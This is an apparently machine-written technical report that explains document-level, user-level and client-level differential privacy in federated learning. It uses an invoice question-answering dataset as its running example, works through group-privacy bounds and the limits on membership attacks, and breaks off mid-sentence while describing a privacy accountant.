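# Document-Level and User-Level Differential Privacy in Federated Learning: What Each Protects

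## Federated training, differential privacy and the choice of what to protect

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation, such as a trained machine-learning model, can depend on any one entry in its input data. Federated learning lets several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. Engineers often combine the two, and must then decide what counts as one entry.

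Suppose ten companies train a shared model to read invoices, and each holds a few thousand invoices from a few hundred suppliers. They might want to protect the contents of a single invoice, such as its amount, its date and the account it names. Or they might want to hide whether a given supplier's invoices were in the collection, since a rival could learn from this that one of the ten companies buys from that supplier. A procedure that hides each individual invoice can still reveal the supplier, because the same name, logo and tax number appear on every invoice the supplier sends.

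### The invoice collection

This case exists as a research dataset called PFL-DocVQA. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it from real business documents in public archives for *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*. The model receives an image of the invoice, the text that character-recognition software has read from it, and a question such as "What is the provider of this document?", and it has to write the answer. "Provider" means the supplier that issued the invoice, both in the dataset and in the rest of this report.

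The invoices are real, but the ten companies are simulated. The researchers split the training documents among ten clients (parties that train locally in a federation), each with its own set of providers. They want to hide the provider's identity, which the name, email address, logo or even page layout could reveal.

The training set holds 24,900 documents from 4,149 providers, with about 221,000 questions and answers. Each client has between 400 and 429 providers and between 1,932 and 4,543 documents. Providers have six documents on average, but the number varies widely. Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), who ran a public contest on this dataset, found in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* that one provider has 2,283 documents, half of its client's total, and another has 531. Without those two, the average drops to 5.3.

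Tito and colleagues also set aside 850 invoices for attacking the trained models. Of these, 425 come from 307 providers whose other invoices were in the training data, and 425 come from 353 providers absent from the training data. An attacker who can tell the two groups of providers apart by querying a model has learned which providers were in the training data.

### Federated averaging

The standard way to train in a federation is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with phones in mind. A central server coordinates the clients, and training proceeds in rounds:

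1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, for one or more passes.
3. Each chosen client returns its update, meaning the difference between the model it received and the model it ended up with. (Returning the new model itself comes to the same thing.)
4. The server averages what came back, and the result is the model for the next round.

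The original method gives more weight to clients with more data when it averages their models. If client *k* holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and ends the round with model $w^k$, the new shared model is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k$. When every client takes part and makes just one training step on all its data, the result is exactly the same as one step on a single computer holding all the data. Longer local training breaks that equivalence but reduces the number of rounds, which are the main bottleneck when clients have slow connections. McMahan and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than training that synchronises after every step.

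Tito and colleagues trained on the invoices for ten rounds, with two of the ten clients taking part in each. The server and the clients exchanged about 45 gigabytes of model weights, and no invoice left its company.

### What still leaks, and to whom

The updates are computed from the invoices, though, so they carry information about them. McMahan and colleagues give the example, in a footnote, of a bag-of-words language model with separate weights for each word. A weight changes in training only if its word occurs in the data, so the changed weights show which words the user typed. Larger, denser models are harder to attack, but Tobaben and colleagues note in their survey of attacks that "gradient inversion" can accurately reconstruct training data even from these models' updates.

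The finished model can also leak training data, even after the updates are deleted. Tito and colleagues blurred the provider's name on an invoice image, deleted it from the accompanying text, and asked models who the provider was. In one example, a model trained without privacy protection correctly answered "WMTW", which the researchers attributed to memorization of the training invoices. A model trained with differential privacy answered incorrectly.

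A membership attack uses such differences in behaviour to guess whether certain data were part of a model's training. The attacker queries the model and looks at how accurate or confident its answers are. Usually the attacker is testing for one record, such as a particular invoice. An owner membership attack tests for the data owner, the person or organisation whose information the records carry. In the invoice case the owner is the provider, and the attacker can query the model with any invoice from that provider, even one that was not used in training. This is a more realistic assumption than access to a training document, since providers send invoices to many customers.

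Three parties could try this. The server sees the most, because it receives the update of each chosen client in each round. Another client sees the shared model whenever it takes part, and can compare successive versions. A user of the finished model may see only its answers. Tito and colleagues designed their protection against someone who can inspect the shared model after every round but follows the training protocol. That covers a curious client and any later user. Whether it covers the server depends on who adds the noise and when.

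### The definition

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, one on the full data and one on the same data with a single unit taken out. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models, some more probable than others. The requirement is that the two sets of probabilities be close. In symbols, a random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and for any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

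$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

$S$ might be "all models that answer WMTW when the name is blurred". If such a model is nearly as probable without WMTW's invoices as with them, then seeing one tells an observer little about whether WMTW was there. The inequality has to hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped as well. (Some papers replace a unit instead of removing it, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, rate as roughly twice as strong a condition at the same ε.)

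The privacy budget consists of two numbers, ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. If δ is 0, an attacker who starts at even odds on whether a unit was in the data can reach odds of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1 after seeing the output. At ε = 1 that limit is 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of being right. At ε = 4 it is 55 to 1, or 98%. At ε = 8 it is about 3,000 to 1, so this bound on its own rules out very little.

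Ponomareva and colleagues call privacy budgets below ten reasonable and reserve "strong" for those under one. The contest that Tobaben and colleagues ran set budgets of 1, 4 and 8. The argument for accepting larger budgets is that the definition guards against an attacker who already knows every other entry in the dataset and has large computing resources, while real attackers know much less. This is sensible, but it relies on how attacks turn out in practice rather than on the proof, so attack experiments matter a great deal for judging these systems.

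The other number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes where the ε limit fails. Ponomareva and colleagues advise keeping it below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the data, and give $1/N^{1.1}$ as an example. The invoice work uses a δ of 0.00001. By that example the limit would be about 0.0001 for 4,149 providers and about 0.000015 for 24,900 documents, so the chosen value is below both, though only narrowly for documents.

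The definition also implies that anything people do with the model without going back to the data uses no more of the privacy budget, so a company can publish the model or answer any number of questions with it. The budget limits how much the model can reveal that depends on a particular unit having been in the training data. The model may still reveal general patterns, such as what invoices from television stations tend to look like, even to people who then use them to recognise such an invoice.

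### Choosing the unit

Whoever sets up the training chooses the privacy unit, because the inequality does not define it. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one unit is very different from ε = 1 for another. For the invoices, the natural choices are one document, everything from one provider, or everything one client holds.

Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a banking assistant. A customer's account number appears in several of their conversations with it. Protecting each conversation separately can fail to stop the model from memorising the number, because removing any one conversation would leave the number in the others. Invoices repeat information even more, since a provider's name and tax details are meant to be identical on every one. Tobaben and colleagues required contestants in their contest to protect each provider's whole contribution rather than single documents, because an attacker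 could combine what leaks from many documents of one provider.

Larger units are harder to protect because there are fewer of them to mask each one's contribution. Ponomareva and colleagues put the usual minimum for privately fine-tuning a large language model at tens of thousands of units. The invoice training set has 24,900 documents, 4,149 providers and ten clients, so only the documents meet that minimum. The minimum is a rule of thumb, and the invoice model is small by today's standards (about 250 million parameters), but the comparison suggests that a guarantee for providers will reduce accuracy noticeably more than one for documents, and that a guarantee for whole clients is infeasible with only ten of them.

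### Clipping and noise

To guarantee differential privacy, a training procedure must limit how much any one unit, such as a document or user, can change the model, and it must add enough random noise to mask a change of that size.

The cap is called clipping. For each unit, the procedure computes an update, which is a long list of numbers treated as a vector. If the vector is longer than a fixed bound $C$, the procedure scales it down to length $C$ without changing its direction; otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. The contest's baseline used $C = 0.5$, so an update of length 2 from one provider's invoices would be scaled down to length 0.5, while an update of length 0.3 would stay the same.

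The procedure then sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum. The factor σ is called the noise multiplier. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one unit shifts the sum by at most $C$, so the noise makes it hard for an observer to tell whether that unit was included. A larger σ means a smaller ε and a less accurate model.

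Each round uses some of the privacy budget because it lets an observer see another result computed from the data. Sampling units at random in each round slows this, because an observer can't be sure that a given unit was included. Accounting methods add up the privacy loss over all rounds, and the designer chooses σ so that the total reaches the target ε at the end of training.

The choice of unit is applied at the clipping step. If the procedure clips each document's contribution, a provider with six documents in the same round can shift the sum by up to $6C$, but the noise is calibrated to hide a shift of only $C$. The provider with 2,283 documents could in principle shift it by $2{,}283C$. Group privacy converts a guarantee about one document into a weaker one about several, but the guarantee weakens quickly with numbers like these. If the procedure instead clips each provider's combined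 update, the same cap applies to every provider, however many documents it has.

Which parties must be trusted depends on who adds the noise. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than seventy papers in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*. They found that work protecting single records usually assumes a curious server, and each client clips and adds full noise before sending anything. When the goal is to protect whole clients, papers usually assume an honest server that collects the raw updates and adds the noise itself. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, can remove the need to assume an honest server.

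The provider-level algorithm of Tito and colleagues is an intermediate case. Each selected client clips per provider and adds only its share of the noise, so the full amount is present only after the server combines the updates. Anyone who sees only the combined model sees it with the full noise. With two clients in a round, a server that reads one client's update before averaging sees it with about 71% of the noise, and the stated budget doesn't cover that case.

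### Phones and institutions

Federated learning began with phones. McMahan and colleagues expected far more clients than examples per client, and expected each client to have a slow connection and take part only while charging on wi-fi. This is known as the cross-device setting, which Fu and colleagues contrast with the cross-silo setting, where the clients are a small number of companies or other organisations. The ten invoice clients are a cross-silo federation.

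The right unit of protection depends on whose data each client holds. A phone usually has one owner, so protecting everything on it protects that person. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) gives the standard argument that, with thousands or millions of clients, each a private user, protecting single samples may be unsuitable and the whole client should be protected instead. A hospital or company, however, holds data about many people. Protecting the whole hospital as one unit would cover every patient in it, but would reduce model accuracy more than most federations could accept, while record-level protection is weak for a patient with twenty records.

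Researchers can sometimes choose the setting. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) gives one definition for clients that hold many individuals' data and another for clients that are individuals. Its experiments use individual clients, on the grounds that privacy is harder to ensure there and the estimate of privacy loss will therefore be cautious. That is fair for measuring risk, but it doesn't address the invoice problem, where the owners to be protected are neither the clients nor the documents.

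### Names for the three levels

The terminology is inconsistent, and some of the inconsistencies are dangerous, but the different names for protecting a single record are harmless. Ponomareva and colleagues write "example-level" or "instance-level", and Fu and colleagues write "sample-level". *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), a paper on federated optimisation, uses "record-level", and *Hybrid-PDP* (2026), a paper on enforcing record-level and user-level protection at once, uses "item-level" when citing earlier work. These terms all mean the same thing, provided one checks what counts as a record. In text data, a record may be a whole document or just a paragraph, and protecting a paragraph is easier but gives a weaker guarantee.

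The term "user-level" can mislead readers because papers use it for two different units. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), a paper on federated learning over wireless channels, treats two datasets as neighbours if one has all of a user's samples and the other has none of them, so the guarantee protects the data's owner. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same term for protecting an entire client and everything it holds. Fu and colleagues trace this second usage to an assumption that each client has exactly one user. That is mostly true of phones, where the two meanings coincide. In the invoice data, however, a client holds invoices from about 415 providers, so a reader who confused the two meanings would misjudge both the protection and how much it degrades the model. The invoice papers instead use "provider-level"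 or "group-level".

The terms from here on are these:

| Term | One unit is | Invoice example | Also called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level | one document | one invoice | example-, instance-, record-, sample- or item-level |
| User-level | everything one data owner contributed | all invoices from one provider | provider-level, group-level |
| Client-level | everything one client holds | all invoices at one company | sometimes "user-level", where each client is one user |

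## What each guarantee proves about a document and about its owner

Document-level and user-level differential privacy use the same inequality, with the same two parameters, ε and δ. They differ only in which pairs of datasets, called neighbours, the inequality must hold for. The definition of neighbours therefore determines how much the guarantee protects a provider.

### Two definitions of neighbours

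Suppose the training data holds documents from $n$ owners, and write $D_p$ for all the documents of owner $p$.

- **Document-level:** two datasets are neighbours if deleting a single document from one of them gives the other.
- **User-level:** two datasets are neighbours if deleting the whole of $D_p$ from one of them, for a single owner $p$, gives the other.

For the invoices, the document-level definition compares the full training set with 24,900 smaller ones, each short of one invoice. The user-level definition compares it with 4,149 smaller ones, each short of one provider, and in one of those comparisons 2,283 invoices disappear together. (Strictly, the inequality has to hold for every possible dataset and not just this one, but these are the comparisons that matter to the real providers.)

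The invoice work defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a provider, as in this definition. Theoretical papers often replace one owner's data instead. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset as $n$ users with $m$ samples each, and calls two datasets neighbours if they differ in at most one user's samples. If $m = 1$, user-level and document-level privacy are the same, so the choice between them matters only when owners contribute more than one document.

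### What a guarantee for one document implies for six

An owner with several documents still gets something from a document-level guarantee, and a short calculation shows how much. Start from the full data, $D^{(0)}$, and delete an owner's $k$ documents one at a time, which gives $D^{(1)}$, $D^{(2)}$ and so on until none is left in $D^{(k)}$. Each deletion is a step between neighbours, so the inequality applies to each step. For two steps,

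$$\Pr[M(D^{(0)})\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D^{(2)})\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta \;=\; e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D^{(2)})\in S]+\delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}).$$

After $k$ steps the factor in front is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the δ terms add up to a geometric series. The owner's guarantee is therefore

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\;\; \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right).$$

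This rule is called group privacy, and *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi et al., 2023) states it in the same form.

If each invoice is protected with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a provider with six invoices, the average in the collection, gets ε = 6 and a δ of about 0.0023. The δ is the bigger problem because it is about ten times the $1/N$ ceiling, which is 0.00024 for 4,149 providers. With twelve invoices, δ reaches about 0.95, so a procedure that published the provider's invoices in about 95 runs out of 100 would satisfy the guarantee. From the thirteenth invoice on, δ is above 1 and every procedure satisfies the inequality, private or not.

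With a larger budget per invoice, the guarantee becomes meaningless after fewer invoices. At ε = 4 the formula gives a δ above 1 for four or more invoices, and at ε = 8 for three or more.

The same arithmetic applies inside a document. The invoice collection has about nine questions per invoice. If an engineer clipped each question-and-answer pair separately and reported a "record-level" ε of 1, the guarantee for a whole invoice, as a group of nine records, would weaken to ε = 9 with a δ of about 0.05.

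### A tighter rule for Gaussian noise

Group privacy bounds are pessimistic because they have to hold for any procedure with the given ε and δ, including unusual ones. Private training adds Gaussian noise, and in that case the group guarantee can be calculated exactly.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy with a single number, μ. Imagine that someone draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred either at 0 or at μ, and asks which curve it came from. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least that hard. When a procedure releases one clipped sum with noise, μ is just one divided by the noise multiplier. Since $k$ documents can shift the sum $k$ times as far as one, a guarantee of μ for one document becomes $k\mu$ for $k$ documents. An exact formula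 turns μ back into ε and δ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and $a=\varepsilon/\mu-\mu/2$, it is

$$\delta=\Phi(-a)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-a-\mu).$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives μ ≈ 0.268. For six invoices, μ rises to 1.61, which converts to an ε of about 7.7 at the same δ.

| Invoices from one provider | Any procedure (group privacy) | μ, for one Gaussian release | ε at δ = 0.00001, for one Gaussian release |
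|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 2 | ε = 2, δ = 0.00004 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 6 | ε = 6, δ = 0.0023 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 12 | ε = 12, δ = 0.95 | 3.2 | 18 |

The Gaussian calculation's ε of 7.7 is higher than 6, but its δ is more than 200 times smaller. With a δ of 0.0023, the same as for the ε of 6, the Gaussian calculation gives an ε of about 5.3.

Dong and colleagues regard a μ of up to 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline, 3 as basically non-private, and 6 or more as almost no protection. By that scale, a document-level ε of 1 is good protection for one invoice, borderline for a provider with four, and next to useless for a provider with a dozen. Even in this more favourable calculation, the average provider in the collection has a μ above 1.

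Using the Gaussian rule requires knowing that the noise was Gaussian, and ε and δ alone don't show that. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, prove that for any pair with δ above 0, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite μ. So a reader who has only the published ε and δ must use the pessimistic rule.

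The other limit is that training consists of many rounds on random samples of the data, not a single release. Gomez and colleagues find that a single μ describes such training almost exactly if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. The invoice models were trained for far fewer rounds (five in the contest's baseline), so a μ for them would be valid but perhaps loose.

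*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) accounts directly for sampling in DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips gradients and adds noise at every step. When each document enters a batch at random, the batch can contain anywhere from none to all $k$ of an owner's documents, and the note's calculation averages over those cases to get a tight guarantee. This also avoids a numerical problem with the generic rule. To end at δ = 0.00001 for a group, that rule has to start from a far smaller δ for one document, and the software can fail at such tiny values. For this reason, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library sometimes returned an infinite ε for groups when the note came out.

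*ULDP-FL* (2023), a paper on protecting users across organisations, ran into the same instability when it computed ε for groups of 1 to 64 records at δ = 0.00001. It switched to another accounting method, but ε still grew rapidly with group size. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the order of the calculation matters too. When starting from zero-concentrated differential privacy, another way of tracking privacy loss, converting to μ before applying the group rule gives a better result.

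### What a guarantee for an owner implies for one document

A user-level guarantee also protects each document. If a model barely depends on whether all of a provider's invoices were in the training data, it can't depend much on any one of them.

When the definition is "add or remove one owner", the guarantee for a single document can be weaker than the guarantee for its owner. Suppose a provider has six invoices. The dataset with all six and the dataset with only five are not neighbours, because both include the provider. Getting from one to the other takes two steps, removing the provider and then adding it back with five invoices. Group privacy with $k = 2$ then gives up to 2ε for the single invoice, and a δ multiplied by $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$. Under the definition that Levy and colleagues use, an owner's data can change in any way in one step, so the two datasets are neighbours and ε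 stays the same.

The doubling is a worst case. Clipping limits the length of a provider's update but not its direction, so deleting one invoice could in principle reverse the update and shift the sum by $2C$. Deleting one of six similar invoices would normally shift the sum far less.

### How ε limits an attacker

The definition also limits every membership attack, and the step from one to the other is short. An attacker looks at the model and says either "in" or "out". Let $S$ be the set of models for which the answer is "in". The chance of saying "in" when the unit was in the data is the true positive rate, $\Pr[M(D)\in S]$. The chance of saying it when the unit was absent is the false positive rate, $\Pr[M(D')\in S]$. The inequality then reads

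$$\text{true positive rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta .$$

Under a document-level guarantee this limits attacks on one document, and under a user-level guarantee it limits attacks on an owner.

Applying the same inequality to the answer "out" gives a second limit. Together, the two limits cap the attacker's accuracy at $(e^{\varepsilon}+\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ on a balanced test, where half the units were in the training data. This cap agrees with the earlier limits on an attacker's odds at ε = 1 and ε = 4, and it is 99.97% at ε = 8.

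Yet attacks on models with ε = 8 often do badly, partly because a single pair of ε and δ values describes the limits on an attacker imprecisely. A curve giving the highest possible true positive rate at each false positive rate describes them better. Gomez and colleagues compare the two for an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Based on the pair alone, an attacker who accepts 10% false positives might identify more than 99.9% of the training images. The full curve shows that the attacker can identify at most 61%.

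If the training behaves like Gaussian noise, their conversion from ε to μ gives the same comparison for the three budgets in the invoice contest. All the figures use δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest accuracy, from ε and δ alone | Highest accuracy, Gaussian | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from ε and δ alone | The same, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 68% | 55% | 8% |
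| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 99.97% | 26% |

An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, but under it an attacker who wants to be rarely wrong can identify at most about a quarter of the units.

In the Gaussian figures, for a provider with six invoices, a document-level ε of 1 caps an attacker's accuracy at 79% and the true positive rate at 1% false positives at about 24%. A provider-level ε of 8 gives nearly the same caps. For a provider with twelve invoices, the document-level caps rise to 95% and 81%, while the provider-level caps stay the same.

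Comparing ε values across the two levels without this conversion is risky even before considering groups, because people often set δ according to the number of units, and there are six times as many invoices as providers. Gomez and colleagues point out that ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

Attacks are also weak for a reason the curve doesn't capture, which is that real attackers know less than the definition assumes. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) defines a weaker notion, practical membership privacy, for an attacker who knows roughly what kind of data went in but isn't certain of any record. That uncertainty acts as extra noise, since the attacker can't work out what the model would have looked like without the target. This helps less against a company inside the federation than against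 an outsider, because the company knows its own invoices. It doesn't help at all when the dataset has just one record, because practical membership privacy is then the same as differential privacy.

The formal limit is still correct. Gomez and colleagues note that when auditors choose the whole training set, often a bizarre one, their attacks come close to the calculated curve. An ordinary dataset may be much safer, but only attack experiments can show this, and only for the attacks that someone has tried.

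### Which secrets each guarantee covers

What a provider wants to hide may sit in one invoice, in all of them, or somewhere else entirely.

| Secret | Document-level | User-level |
|---|---|---|
| The amount on one invoice | Yes | Yes, with up to twice the ε |
| A name or tax number on all of a provider's invoices | Weaker with every further invoice | Yes |
| The fact that the provider's invoices were in the data | Only if there was one invoice; otherwise weaker with every further one | Yes |
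| Facts about the provider in other people's documents | No, except for what a single document adds | No |
| General patterns, such as how invoices in one trade look | No | No |
| Invoices that the model reads only after training | No | No |

The second and third rows matter most for the invoice collection. Tito and colleagues chose the name, email address and tax number for their memorisation tests because a model is more likely to memorise details that never change.

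User-level protection has a gap in the fourth row because documents in someone else's unit may mention the provider, such as a customer's letter or another supplier's invoice that names it as a subcontractor. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that user-level privacy can still fail to stop such leaks in text data, and they cite an argument by Brown and colleagues (2022) that the ideal unit would be the secret itself, wherever it occurs. That would be the right unit, but using it would require finding every mention of every secret. Even grouping documents by owner takes work. Tito and colleagues sorted the invoices by provider semi-automatically, and any invoice filed under the wrong provider would be outside its true provider's protection. A section below covers the related problem of a provider whose invoices are spread over several companies.

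The last row is easy to overlook because it concerns the same kind of document, but the guarantee compares only training sets. If a company gives the finished model a new invoice, the model can repeat anything on it to whoever is asking questions, whatever the value of ε. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that their contest covered only training and left out other parts of the system that might leak.

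Document-level protection is enough if each owner has exactly one document, because it then protects the owner too. It is also enough if the secret appears in only one document, such as a one-off payment, but not a monthly fee that appears on every invoice. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest keeping only one text from each user, so that the document-level guarantee covers the user as well. For the invoices, this would leave 4,149 of the 24,900 documents, discarding five-sixths of the training data.

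Ponomareva and colleagues found that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the privacy unit, which suggests that they protect single examples.

### How much harder it is to protect an owner

Keeping only one document per owner wastes data, and theorists have studied how much the other documents can help. The basic problem is estimating an average, which a training step also does with its updates. Levy and colleagues show that the obvious methods, adding enough noise to hide the largest effect an owner's $m$ documents could have or relying on group privacy, give the same error due to privacy whether each owner has one document or a hundred.

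Their own method relies on averages being stable. If all owners draw their documents from the same source, their averages over $m$ documents each typically lie within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ of one another. The algorithm first privately finds the narrow range containing these averages, then adds noise in proportion to that range instead of the much wider range of values a single document could take. With $n$ owners, the error due to privacy falls as $1/(n\sqrt{m})$.

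Under this theory, with 4,149 providers holding six invoices each, the privacy error of a user-level guarantee is about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times that of a document-level guarantee on the same documents, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the obvious methods, it would be six times the document-level error. Six times as many providers would reduce the user-level error by a factor of six, but six times as many invoices per provider would reduce it by a factor of only about 2.4.

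This gain depends on the assumption that owners are alike. Levy and colleagues can relax it a little, but extra documents bring no benefit if owners differ in arbitrary ways. Providers differ a lot in name, layout and business, so the real gain is probably smaller than the formula suggests. When owners contribute unequal numbers of documents, the median number replaces $m$, so one owner with thousands of documents doesn't make up for others with few. Levy and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of owners $n$, some error remains even if every owner has infinitely many documents.

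Ghazi and colleagues show that the $\sqrt{m}$ saving is general. Their method turns any document-level private algorithm into a user-level one that needs roughly $\sqrt{m}$ times fewer users. Earlier general conversions worked only if each user had enough examples to solve the task alone, which no invoice provider has. They prove that when documents are independent draws from one source, swapping all of a user's $m$ documents usually raises the privacy loss by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, not $m$. Unlucky datasets can break this pattern, so the algorithm privately checks whether the data is close to one and returns no answer if it is.

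The first step also shows when group privacy overstates the danger. The factor of $k$ assumes that all of an owner's documents push the model in the same direction, but independent documents partly cancel out. A provider's invoices are not independent because they share a name, a logo and a tax number, and they probably do push the model in the same direction on those details.

The algorithm is general but, as Ghazi and colleagues say, computationally inefficient, so nobody can use it to train a model with 250 million parameters.

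All these results assume a trusted party that collects the data and adds the noise once. Without one, each user has to randomise their own message before sending it. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) finds that protecting a user's whole contribution is then about as easy as protecting single samples, and even easier for data with extreme values. This is because a user who protects everything at once can average their samples first and add noise once, while protecting samples one by one means adding noise to each. A phone owner could benefit from this, but an invoice provider could not do so directly, because it takes no part in the federation and its customers hold the invoices.

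## How noise and budget are set for documents and for owners

The privacy unit determines what a training method clips. Three algorithms cover documents, whole clients and providers, and they also differ in who adds the noise.

### Document-level training inside each client

Each client can run DP-SGD on its own documents before it sends anything. In a round, a chosen client works as follows:

1. It starts from the shared model and draws a random batch, taking each of its documents with the same small probability.
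2. For each document in the batch it computes a gradient, the change to the model that would most reduce the error on that document, and clips it to length $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, divides by the expected batch size and takes one training step.
4. It repeats this for many batches and returns the resulting model.

*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) calls the result "silo-specific sample-level" privacy, where a silo is a client. Each client has its own ε and δ and adds enough noise to stay within that budget over all training rounds. Budgets don't add up across clients if no document is held by more than one client. An invoice at a company that chose ε = 1 keeps that guarantee even if another company in the federation chose ε = 8. The guarantee also holds against a dishonest server,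 because the server receives only updates that are already private.

Privacy loss builds up with every training step, and a round has many steps. An average invoice client has 2,490 documents. With batches of about 50, its sampling rate is 0.02, and one pass over the data takes 50 steps, each of which releases a new noisy result.

### Client-level federated averaging

To protect everything a client holds, the training has to limit the client's whole update. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, did this for phone keyboards with an algorithm called DP-FedAvg. It changes federated averaging in four ways:

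1. The server includes each user independently with probability $q$, so the number of users varies from round to round.
2. Each user trains locally as usual, and clips the whole update to a length of at most $S$.
3. The server divides the sum of the updates by the expected number of users, and not by the number who turned up.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise to the average.

The third change halves the noise. If the server divided by the actual number of users, adding one user would change both the numerator and the denominator, and the proven limit on that user's effect would be twice as large.

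With a fixed denominator, one user can shift the average by at most $S$ divided by the expected number of users. If $S$ is 15 and the server expects 1,250 users, the limit is 0.012, and a noise multiplier of 1 means adding noise with standard deviation 0.012 to every number in the average. If $S$ is 20 and the server expects only 100 users, the same multiplier requires noise of 0.2, which McMahan and colleagues found destroys the model. They therefore recommend first measuring how much noise the model tolerates, in small runs with 100 users a round and no meaningful privacy, and then raising the number of users until that amount of noise corresponds to an adequate multiplier.

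The server adds the noise here, so users have to trust it. Secure aggregation reduces the trust required, and *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as common practice in such systems.

### Providers as virtual clients

The invoice algorithm applies the same idea one level down. Tito and colleagues call it FL-PROVIDER-DP, and Tobaben and colleagues call it FL-GROUP-DP, a group being all the documents of one provider. Each provider acts as a "virtual client" inside the company that holds its invoices. A round goes like this:

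1. The server picks a random set of companies and sends them the shared model.
2. Each company picks some or all of its providers at random.
3. For each of these providers, the company goes back to the shared model, trains it on that provider's invoices alone, and records the change.
4. The company clips each provider's change to length $C$ and adds up the clipped changes.
5. It adds its share of the noise, divides by a fixed number $M$ and sends the result.
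6. The server averages what it receives and updates the shared model.

$M$ is fixed at 400, the number of providers in the smallest company, and serves the same purpose as the fixed denominator in DP-FedAvg. The server must also add noise in rounds when the draw picks no company. With ten companies, each picked with probability 0.2, the draw picks no company in about 11% of rounds.

Each round counts as a single release for the budget, however many steps a company trains on one provider's invoices, because clipping comes after local training. This is an advantage over the document-level method, in which every local step counts.

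### Noise shares and secure aggregation

If $|K|$ companies take part, each adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2/|K|$. The variances add up, so the noise in the sum has variance $\sigma^2C^2$, the same as if a trusted server had added it. If each company added the full amount instead, the noise in the sum would have $\sqrt{|K|}$ times the standard deviation it needs. The document-level method has this extra noise because it does not trust the server.

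A single company's update is under-protected until the server has added it to the others, so Tito and colleagues add secure aggregation. In a simplified version with two companies, they agree on a long list of random numbers that the server doesn't know. One company adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it, with all arithmetic wrapping round at a fixed number. Each message looks random by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the two. In this version, if one company drops out halfway, the random numbers don't cancel and the server learns nothing useful.

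The stated budget does not account for a curious company that takes part in the round itself. Such a company knows its own update and its own noise, and can subtract both from the sum. With two companies in a round, this leaves the other company's update with half the noise variance, or 71% of the standard deviation. The stated budget therefore holds against outsiders and companies that sat the round out, but it understates the privacy loss to the other participant. Having each company add the full noise would fix this for two companies, and the shortfall becomes small when many companies take part.

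### Four numbers that determine ε

Once a method has clipped each unit's contribution, four numbers fix ε: the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate $q$, the number of noisy releases $T$, and δ. The size of the model doesn't matter, and neither does the clipping bound, because the noise grows in proportion to it. For the federated models, Tito and colleagues list a bound of 5 at ε = 8 and ε = 4, and a bound of 1 at ε = 1. (A smaller bound means less noise but cuts more of each update away, so they had to tune it.)

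An accountant is a program that turns the four numbers into ε. The simplest would add up the ε of every round, but this overstates the loss, because a very revealing outcome in every single round is extremely improbable. The accountant in the invoice contest tracks the Rényi divergence instead, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It has a setting α, the order, and a higher order gives more weight to rare, revealing outcomes. For a whole-number α, the loss of one round is

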